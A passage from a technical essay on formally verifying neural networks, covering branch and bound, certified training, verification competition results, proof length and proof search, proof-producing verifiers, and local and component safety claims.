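4. Discard every subproblem whose bound is positive, and split the rest again. Here none are left, so the claim holds.

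Better bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. Many verifiers replace an undecided ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. In the example, the second ReLU is never more than (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8)/4, so the margin is at least 0.5*x*₁ − 2.5*x*₂ + 1.2, which cannot fall below 0.2. This proves the claim without splitting. Splitting is still necessary in general, because even relaxations that handle many ReLUs jointly are inexact for some networks, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

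The number of subproblems can double with each undecided ReLU. A million extra ReLUs that are always on or always off for the allowed inputs would slow each pass but add no subproblems. The same network can also be easy or hard to verify depending on the claim. If each pixel may change by only 0.04, the second sum stays between −0.18 and −0.02, both ReLUs are decided, and one interval pass is enough. In tests on image networks, Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty depended on both the size of the allowed change and the size of the network.

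Rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. The first sum in the example, *z*, can be rewritten as ReLU(*z* − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − *z*) + 0.8, and both of these ReLUs are undecided when *z* ranges from 0.5 to 1.1. A tool called ReluSplitter produces harder test cases by turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones. Its networks appear in the annual verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that the competition allows three times as long for them.

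Verifiers have also adopted the clause learning that makes SAT solvers fast. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that records combinations of on and off ReLU states that a search has ruled out, and reuses them when a later query narrows the claim. This made it up to 1.9 times faster. Training the network so that one more ReLU is decided gives roughly the same speedup in the worst case.

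### Training that leaves fewer ReLUs undecided

Ordinary training computes its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) from the network's output on the image itself, which has a margin of 0.8 in the example. Certified training also includes the interval pass in the loss, so the lower bound of −0.1 counts as an error and training adjusts the weights to raise it. For example, training might change the constant in the second sum from −1.1 to −1.3. The sum would then lie between −0.5 and −0.1, its ReLU would always be off, and a single interval pass would show that the margin is at least 0.5.

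A penalty can also act on undecided ReLUs directly. The product of the lowest and highest values of a ReLU's sum is negative exactly when the ReLU is undecided, so penalising negative products pushes each sum to one side of zero. In the original network, the products are 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 for the first ReLU and −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03 for the second.

Another method builds the network from layers that limit how much a change in the input can change the output. Suppose the margin can never move by more than five times the largest pixel change. Pixel changes of up to 0.1 then move it by at most 0.5, so an image with a margin of 0.8 keeps a margin of at least 0.3. The verifier runs the network once and does not need to split the problem into cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for the larger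 of the two perturbation sizes that researchers usually test on small colour photographs.

All these methods restrict what the network can compute. A ReLU that is off for every input near an image contributes nothing to the output there, and a low-sensitivity network's output cannot change much in response to a small detail, even when that detail matters.

### The price in accuracy

Researchers measure the trade-off with two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report both for six recent networks, which a verifier checked on 10,000 test images each, spending at most 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs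 in 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
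| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers, wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinarily trained networks reach about 95% accuracy or more on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy is therefore at least ten percentage points lower for networks protected against changes of 2/255, and nearly forty points lower for those protected against changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to see.

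The wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 classifies more images correctly than the narrower one, yet its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The extra width may have made the network harder to verify without making it less robust. If the property held in every query that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one.

Checking these networks takes powerful hardware. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite for the training, reports using a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains the network to imitate a second network that already resists attacks in tests. This narrows the accuracy gap somewhat, but the paper still uses a seven-layer network and the same small perturbations "to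 align with recent literature".

### Architectures with polynomial verification

A developer can also pick an architecture for which exact verification takes time polynomial in the number of ReLUs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives such algorithms for networks with one hidden layer and for two-level lattice networks. A lattice network computes several linear functions of its input, takes the smallest value in each of several chosen groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of these minima. For example, the groups {*x*, 1} and {0} produce *x* limited to the range from 0 to 1. Any continuous function made of linear pieces can be written in this form.

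To verify a lattice network, the algorithm finds the boundaries where two of the linear functions are equal. The order of the functions from smallest to largest can change only at these boundaries, so in each region between them the network is a single linear function, which a linear program can check. For a network with one output and *n* inputs, the running time grows at most as *M* × *N*^(2*n* + 3), not counting the time for the linear programs.

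The exponent is 7 for two inputs but 6,147 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. For networks with one hidden layer, the parameterized hardness results described earlier make it unlikely that a better algorithm could remove the number of inputs from the exponent. Ferlez and Shoukry add that some deep networks would need exponentially more ReLUs in lattice form, so polynomial time in the size of the lattice may be no improvement. The method suits controllers with two or three sensor inputs but is of little use for a model that takes a long text as input.

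### The largest networks so far

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. It had 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 queries, with time limits of about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Each tool ran on one rented machine, usually with a single 24 GB graphics processor.

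The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 queries, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and disproved it with a counterexample in the other 1,182, more than a third of those settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers that may vary | Queries | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
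| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Networks from certified training | not listed | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63% |

These shares depend on which queries each benchmark includes. The 100-class benchmark leaves out queries that a simple method could prove. The certified-training set deliberately includes 18 queries that α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer in 1,000 seconds.

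The collision-avoidance networks give a fairer picture of progress because they are old. Each has only 300 ReLUs, but even those have too many on-off patterns to check one by one. When researchers first verified the networks in 2017, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query. Two developers built one of these tools, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall, so writing a strong verifier no longer has to take years.

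The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 queries about it allow changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN's total score implies that it settled at least some of them. But VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022, so the maximum network size has not grown for four years.

Memory is one reason. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the memory limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by spreading a network over several processors, though all their experiments used two. Splitting both the weights and the bound calculations cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights. That experiment measured memory use without proving a safety claim. The method gave much looser bounds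 on deeper networks, and they were off by almost 800 on one six-layer network.

Splitting only the stored weights across processors left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It saved no memory during branch and bound, where the verifier adjusts the slope of the line that approximates each undecided ReLU, separately in every subproblem. For one small network, these slopes took up about 1.5 GB and the weights only 1.5 MB. So even memory depends more on the number of ReLUs and subproblems than on the number of parameters, and adding processors to hold the weights does not remove the memory limit.

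### Transformers and language models

Kimi K2, with its trillion parameters, is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. It is more than 13 million times the size of the competition's two image transformers, which have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced the usual normalisation step to make verification easier. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the claims allow pixel changes of just 1/255. It follows from the published totals that α,β-CROWN settled at least 82 of the 200 queries.

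Counting undecided ReLUs is also less useful for transformers. Attention multiplies signals by one another and passes the scores through softmax, which is curved everywhere. A verifier has to approximate these operations, because the network remains nonlinear even when every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

No published proof seems to cover the behaviour of a whole language model of frontier size, even for small changes to one prompt. In the competition's language benchmark, the verifier checks only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which is separate from the language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and the classifier uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence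 and its paraphrases. The language model could still map a new paraphrase to a point outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

*BEAVER* (2025) concerns large language models, but it examines the texts a model can generate and does not bound the calculations inside it. According to *Veriphi* (2026), it explores these texts systematically under constraints that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues, such as "never print this password." The resulting guarantee covers generated text but does not extend to every prompt a user might write. Other researchers have begun to adapt bound-based methods to large GPT models, and the competition report cites a 2026 preprint on one such system, ZonoGPT.

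### Few inputs or small changes

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes the fair criticism that formal methods scale poorly with model size and give no useful information about inputs beyond the certified perturbation. But verification works for more than tiny changes to images. The competition's controller certificates cover every state in a bounded region, and other queries concern power grids, database indexes and the stability of a flying drone.

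Verifiers have proved claims about the whole input range of networks with only a few inputs, but for networks with thousands of inputs, nearly all the proofs cover small neighbourhoods of known examples. We would expect this because verification gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Better tools have extended what can be proved, but the pattern remains. The claim that no prompt makes a language model help with a weapon covers a wide range of a very large input, and no result in the competition is close to that.

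For small controllers, premise 3 is false, because developers can build and train networks that take minutes to verify. For frontier models, it is still a reasonable forecast. Certified training could weaken it, but a developer would have to find a version that works for transformers and accept a loss of capability. On small photographs, certified training already lowers accuracy by at least ten points to protect against changes that people can hardly see.

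## Proof length, and whether AI can find the proofs

If a developer's verifiers all run out of time, a mathematician or an AI system might still find a proof about the specific model the developer needs to verify. According to Premise 4, this won't work because the proofs are too long. To evaluate that premise, we need to ask separately whether a short proof exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a simple program can check it.

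### Short proofs for every safe case

In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave a broad definition of a proof system for showing that logical formulas are unsatisfiable. Any format counts if a program can check a proof in time polynomial in its length, and if all unsatisfiable formulas, and no others, have proofs. Examples include a complete list of assignments with a false clause marked for each, and proofs from the axioms of set theory. Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas if and only if NP equals coNP.

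If a proof system has a short proof of unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula, those proofs are certificates for the yes answers of a coNP-complete problem, so NP equals coNP. The same would follow if every safe network had a short certificate. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates of some kind, and those certificates form a proof system.

If the classes differ, the limit applies equally to a person, a solver and an AI system, because it concerns the length of the text that the checker reads. It does not cover protocols in which the checker questions the prover. The theorem also does not show which formulas have long proofs. To find such formulas, researchers have to fix a proof system, and so far they have succeeded only with fairly weak ones.

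### Pigeons and holes

The pigeonhole formulas are the classic example. With three pigeons and two holes, the formula has six variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and nine clauses. Three clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and six forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

Resolution, the proof system behind most SAT solvers, has a single rule, which derives "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*". A proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. His result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and it holds for every solver confined to resolution, however well the solver's steps are chosen.

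People prove the same fact by counting. Let each variable be 1 if true and 0 if false, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three pigeons' variables for one hole. The clauses require *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* each to be at most 1. Adding these gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≤ 3, so *a* + *b* + *c* is at most 1.5. Since it is a whole number, it is at most 1. Two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, but the clauses require three. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 is essential, because setting all six variables to 1/2 satisfies every inequality before that step.

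A proof system called cutting planes allows exactly these moves, and its pigeonhole proofs have polynomial length. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997 that some other families of formulas have no polynomial-length proofs in it. For the ordinary textbook rules of propositional logic, known as Frege systems, nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs proofs of more than polynomial length. Set theory is stronger still, so nobody has proved that any family of unsatisfiable formulas needs such long proofs in the mathematics people actually use.

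### A network with a one-line proof and 10³⁰ cases

The same gap between weak and strong methods occurs in network verification. For example, a network could take 201 inputs between 0 and 1 and output the sum of |2*x* − 1| over all inputs *x*, using two ReLUs to compute each term. Each term is 1 when its input is 0 or 1 and smaller in between, so the output is at most 201. Suppose the specification allows only inputs that add up to exactly 100.5, and the claim is that the output stays below 201.

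The claim has a one-line proof. The output can reach 201 only if every input is 0 or 1, but then the inputs add up to a whole number.

Now suppose a verifier splits on the ReLUs, deciding whether each input lies above or below 1/2. Until it splits on an input, the usual straight-line bounds allow that input's term to be 1 whatever the input's value. On a branch with at most 99 inputs fixed above 1/2 and at most 99 fixed below, the verifier therefore cannot rule out that every term equals 1, with the inputs fixed above at 1, those fixed below at 0, and the rest bringing the total to 100.5. Each branch therefore needs at least 100 splits, in whatever order the verifier makes them, and the tree has at least 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰. Robert Jeroslow used this parity trick in 1974 against branch and bound for problems with whole-number variables.

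A split-based verifier can thus fail completely on a network with 402 ReLUs even when a one-sentence proof exists. This counts against premise 4. The length of the proofs that current verifiers produce is poor evidence of how long a proof has to be.

### Claims that cannot all have short certificates

For some harder claims, long proofs are unavoidable even if NP equals coNP. One example is the claim that a transformer accepts no text up to a length written in binary, which is coNEXPTIME-complete for the encoders with rich position codes described earlier. (coNEXPTIME is to NEXPTIME what coNP is to NP.)

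Suppose every true claim of this type had a short, quickly checked certificate. Then coNEXPTIME would lie inside NP. Swapping yes and no answers would also put NEXPTIME inside coNP. Exhaustive search solves every problem in coNP in exponential time, and every problem solvable in exponential time belongs to coNEXPTIME, which by assumption lies inside NP. So NEXPTIME would lie inside NP, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1970s.

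Some of these claims are therefore true but have no short proof in any proof system. The argument does not extend to a deployed language model with a fixed context window, because the safety claim is then in coNP, where the lower bound on proof length still depends on the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP.

### Finding a short proof that exists

A short proof is useful only if someone can find it. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, showed that unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can find, for every formula that has a resolution proof, one that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest. They also showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with polynomial-length proofs from formulas with no proof shorter than nearly exponential length.

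The proof uses resolution to reason about resolution proofs. Given a formula *F*, we write a second formula *G*, which states that *F* has a resolution proof of unsatisfiability of a given length. If *F* is satisfiable, *G* is false, because an assignment that makes *F* true would also have to make every line of the supposed proof true, and the last line is the empty clause, which is false. We can write this argument as a short resolution proof.

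If *F* is unsatisfiable, resolution has no such shortcut. *Resolution Lower Bounds for Refutation Statements* (2019) gives an exponential lower bound on proof length for statements like *G*, and Atserias and Müller used a modified version of *G*. A program that could quickly find a short proof whenever one exists would find one for *G* exactly when *F* is satisfiable, so it would quickly solve an NP-complete problem.

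Stronger proof systems do not make the search easier. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) extends the NP-hardness result to a version of resolution whose lines can contain small groups of literals joined by "and". For Frege systems, Bonet, Pitassi and Raz showed in 2000 that efficient proof search would make it easy to factor certain large numbers, which cryptographers assume is hard. A stronger system can shorten proofs enormously, as with the pigeonhole principle, but it also gives the prover more to search through.

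An AI prover is an algorithm, so these theorems apply to it. However, they concern worst-case formulas, just as the hardness theorems for verification concern worst-case networks. Mathematicians regularly find proofs in systems where the general search problem is probably intractable.

### The proofs that network verifiers write

The usual written proof for a network is a tree that records the verifier's splits. At each leaf, every ReLU that matters is on or off, or the verifier has replaced it with linear bounds, so only linear inequalities remain. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add the results to get an obvious contradiction. The list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, is the proof for that leaf.

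The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of branch and bound gives a complete example. Its margin is ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 6 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.1), with *x*₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The proof starts with a lemma that the first ReLU is always on. It then splits into two cases, with the second ReLU on or off, and in each case derives a contradiction from the assumption that the margin is at most 0.

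| Leaf | Multipliers and inequalities | They add up to |
|---|---|---|
| second ReLU off | 2 × (*x*₁ ≥ 0.5), 1 × (*x*₂ ≤ 0.5), 1 × (2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0) | 0.5 ≤ 0 |
| second ReLU on | 4 × (*x*₁ ≤ 0.7), 7 × (*x*₂ ≤ 0.5), 1 × (6.6 − 4*x*₁ − 7*x*₂ ≤ 0) | 0.3 ≤ 0 |

Checking these numbers does not require knowing how the verifier found them. In Gokavarapu (2025), *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, the checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining constants contradict each other. The preprint also proves that a leaf with *d* variables never needs more than *d* + 1 non-zero multipliers. Both leaves above have two variables and use three non-zero multipliers.

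In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this type to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could prove its "holds" answers. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, writing the proofs slowed verification by 5.7% on average. The checker examined more than 1.46 million leaves and rejected 77. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed that the verifier's answers were right, although its proofs were flawed.

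These proofs are long, partly because the verifier stores every lemma it derives, whether or not the final contradiction uses it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shorten them by working backwards from each contradiction and keeping only the lemmas it depends on. They also remove lemmas if the contradiction still holds without them. A leaf's sum only has to be negative, so if it is −2 and a lemma contributes −1 of that, the proof works without the lemma. The table gives average results for four benchmarks, where proof size is the total number of vectors for leaves and lemmas.

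| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Sentence classifier | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 6 s | 1 s |
| Images of handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

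Across all six benchmarks in the paper, proofs shrank by 37% to 82%. Shrinking them also saves memory. The original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries. The version that only removes unused lemmas never ran out of memory, but it timed out on 29.

The averages cover only queries that every version solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Still, they show that proof length depends only loosely on network size. The digit networks have almost six times as many ReLUs as the collision-avoidance networks, yet their proofs have about a sixth as many vectors. This is probably because the claims about digits cover small neighbourhoods of single images, where most ReLUs are already fixed as active or inactive.

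The order in which a verifier splits ReLUs also affects proof length. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives an example of a small network where splitting one ReLU first produces a case that immediately contradicts the claim's negation, while splitting the other first produces no such case. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the splits, which is a modest but direct way for AI to shorten proofs about networks.

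### Checking the checker

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format, so that an independent program can check them in exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs were valid, and the checks caught real errors. The checker rejected two proofs on the controller benchmark. On another query, the verifier wrongly returned "holds", but its proof contained marked gaps at the cases that could have caused the error.

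This reliability limits the size of network a tool can handle. The largest networks in the PICID tests had 1,024 ReLUs, and according to the paper, PICID does not scale as well as the leading verifiers. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier that can also write proofs, settled all 180 collision-avoidance queries, while the parallel version of PICID settled 155. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 "holds" answers came with a proof that passed its check within the limits, compared with 98 of 110 for PICID. NeuralSAT's checker also relies on floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can cause errors there too.

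The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker in a language that lets programmers both run a program and prove theorems about it (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). They proved that whenever the checker accepts a proof tree, no bad input exists. Their argument starts at the leaves, where Farkas' lemma rules out bad inputs, and works up the tree, using the fact that the two cases at each split cover every possibility. In tests, the checker accepted all 456 proofs, which came from networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs. It took about 25 seconds per proof, compared with 0.003 to 0.03 seconds for Marabou's own unverified checker.

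The computation needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length, so a factor of a thousand or more can still be manageable. For a feedforward network, checking one leaf takes roughly one multiplication per weight, about as many as running the network once. With a trillion weights, checking 50,000 leaves would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A large computing cluster could do this even if exact arithmetic made each multiplication a thousand times slower. No hardware could check a tree with 10³⁰ leaves.

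### Understanding as a way to shorten proofs

The 201-input network has a one-line proof because its function is easy to understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a trained network also shortens proofs about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a network's weights carry out.

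"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. With four numbers chosen from 64 possible values, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. If a program confirms from the weights that the largest number always gets sufficiently more attention than the others, the proof can treat many sequences together and assume the worst case for the other numbers in each.

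The team wrote 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But for a given level of understanding, shortening the proof made the bound looser.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as structureless noise, meaning small deviations of the weights from the clean algorithm. A proof that doesn't track each deviation must assume they add up in the worst way. For example, a thousand deviations of 0.01 with random signs usually shift a sum by about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 10. A proof about a one-layer model can often tolerate this extra allowance. With more layers, the worst-case allowances compound, and the final bound soon becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

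Follow-up work has continued to use small models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine the 120 rearrangements of five objects (*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, 2024). Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proofs ran about three times faster than trying every input, which is a small saving for networks that the researchers understood unusually well.

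*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to simplify a network without understanding it. A program merges units with similar ranges of values to get a smaller network and adds a margin for the error. The proof then shows that the smaller network is safe and that its range of outputs always includes the original network's output. The paper describes work in progress and reports no experiments. The method faces an obstacle similar to the one Gross and colleagues faced, because each merger widens the margin, and if the margin is too wide, the proof that the smaller network is safe fails.

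### What AI provers can do

AI systems have become good at finding formal proofs. Most of them work in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, so a wrong proof cannot pass. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The same year, Math Inc.'s Gauss built on work by human experts to complete a Lean proof, about 25,000 lines long, of a strong form of the prime number theorem. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together settled problem 728 on a public list of Paul Erdős's questions with a Lean proof.

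These results suggest that the worst-case theorems about proof search matter little for the statements mathematicians care about, but they give no evidence about whether a frontier model has a short safety proof.

One difference is the size of the statement. An Erdős problem takes a few lines of Lean, whereas a claim about Kimi K2 includes a trillion weights, or about two terabytes of data. The proof has to account for nearly every weight that can affect the output, because if it ignored one, somebody could change that weight to make the model unsafe and the proof would still pass. Most of the proof would therefore be calculation, organised by general theorems.

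A safety proof could be far longer than the model and still be checkable. In 2017 Marijn Heule settled Schur Number Five, a question about colouring whole numbers, with a computer-generated proof of about two petabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of Kimi K2's weights. A formally verified program checked the proof.

The harder problem is to find general theorems that make the calculation manageable. Mathematicians usually work on statements that somebody expects to be true for a reason. A trained model might also be safe for a reason, for instance because one mechanism detects dangerous requests and controls everything that follows. An AI system good at both interpretability and formal proof might find such a mechanism and prove that it works, and no known theorem rules this out. But the model might be safe only because billions of small effects never happen to combine badly. Proving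 that would require bounding every combination, and the work on small transformers shows that such bounds quickly become useless.

Code that AI systems write is easier for AI provers to verify than a trained model's weights, because the code's author can choose a structure that suits the proof. Nobody chooses the structure of the weights to suit a proof, so better provers will help with a frontier model only as far as training happens to leave structure that a proof can use. It is still unclear how much of that structure exists.

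Premise 4 is therefore stronger than anything anyone has shown. It is probably right for split-based proofs about large models, since those proofs can double in length with every undecided ReLU. But nobody has a lower bound on the length of ordinary mathematical proofs about any trained network, or a method that produces a usable proof of this kind for a large one.

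## Local claims and claims about components

Under premise 1, assurance requires one claim that covers the whole model on every allowed input. A developer may be able to prove smaller claims instead. A local claim covers all inputs near a given one, such as every image whose pixels are all within two brightness steps of those in a particular photograph. A component claim is a guarantee about the output of one part of a system, provided that part's input meets a condition.

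### The neighbourhood of one input

Local claims are popular partly because they are easy to state. For example, "small changes to this picture leave the label the same" is precise enough to prove. By contrast, Bollig points out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network to recognize them.

The theorem of Froese and colleagues implies that local claims are as hard to decide as global ones in the worst case, and that deciding whether a local claim fails is NP-hard. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) gives this hardness as the reason most methods only compute bounds on the output. Local claims are often easier in practice because most ReLUs stay either on or off throughout a small box of inputs.

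The main weakness of local claims is coverage. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If every number may change by up to two in either direction, one local claim covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. That is far more than anybody could test, but only about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. The fraction exaggerates the problem, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would produce. Still, a second photograph of the same object will almost always fall outside the claim, because moving the camera slightly changes many of the numbers by more than two. A certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images means proofs of about 6,600 such claims, which are unlikely to cover the next photograph.

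A developer could run the verifier on each photograph as it arrives, but nobody knows the right label at that point. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that attacked inputs can have certificates too. Suppose a classifier reads a single number and answers "stop" above 0.5 and "go" below. A stop sign produces 0.55, and an attacker shifts it to 0.4. A verifier can prove that every input within 0.09 of 0.4 gets the answer "go", but around the original 0.55 it can prove "stop" only for distances below 0.05. The attacked input has the larger certificate, so the size of a certificate does not reveal an attack.

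In *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) search for the largest box around an input within which the label stays the same, calling a verifier to check candidate boxes. The search is quick if every pixel may change by the same amount. If the label is stable for one amount, it is stable for any smaller amount, so a binary search over 256 brightness levels needs about eight calls to the verifier. Their companion paper, *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal*, gives logarithmic algorithms for these symmetric boxes.

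Giving every pixel the same allowance makes the box smaller than necessary, because a pixel in the corner may matter much less than one in the middle. But if allowances can differ, finding the box with the largest volume is infeasible for any method that relies on verifier calls, even if the verifier answers instantly. Suppose, for example, that an image has 100 pixels. Any 49 of them can vary freely without changing the label, and so can one particular set of 50, but no other set of 50 or more can. Yes-or-no answers about other sets don't help locate that one, so a search may have to try about 10²⁹ sets of 50.

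Papamichail and colleagues therefore measure a box by its apothem, which in geometry is the distance from the centre of a polygon to its side. The number of calls they need to find the best box by this measure grows only linearly with the diameter of the input domain. In a preliminary comparison on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long as with earlier methods. This improvement hardly affects coverage. Doubling every edge of a box around a 784-pixel image multiplies its volume by about 10²³⁶, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images.

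### Nearness for video and text

A box also describes many realistic changes poorly. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, observe that the usual box for video assumes an attacker who can add noise to every frame, whereas real disturbances follow patterns in space and time.

Local claims are harder to prove for text. If "near" means that one token may change, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours with a vocabulary of 100,000, and a developer can prove the claim by running the model on all of them. If two tokens may change, there are about 2 × 10¹² neighbours.

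A local claim about texts that differ by only a few words mostly covers the wrong texts. "Only mix these outdoors" and "only mix these indoors" differ by one word but give opposite advice, while a user who rephrases a request may change every token in it. Researchers can instead make the claim about a box around the numbers that a model computes from a text, as the verification competition's language benchmark does, but a new paraphrase may fall outside that box.

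The claim that no prompt makes a model help with a weapon is about every possible prompt. Proving it from local claims would require covering the whole input space, and covering all 20-token prompts with one-token neighbourhoods would take more than 10⁹³ neighbourhoods.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Component claims are more promising, because a few of them can add up to a universal claim. For a system in which one part feeds another, the simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises and a conclusion:

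- If the first part's input meets condition *A*, its output meets condition *J*.
- If the second part's input meets *J*, its output meets *G*.
- Therefore, if the system's input meets *A*, its output meets *G*.

*J* is the condition at the join. Whoever proves the first premise can ignore how the second part works, and the other way round.

Checking a network in parts can greatly reduce the number of cases. A network with 60 undecided ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. If we cut the network into three parts with 20 undecided ReLUs each and put a condition at each of the two joins, we add the parts' case counts instead of multiplying them. This gives up to 3 × 2²⁰ cases, or about 3.1 million, which would take about three seconds to check at the same rate.

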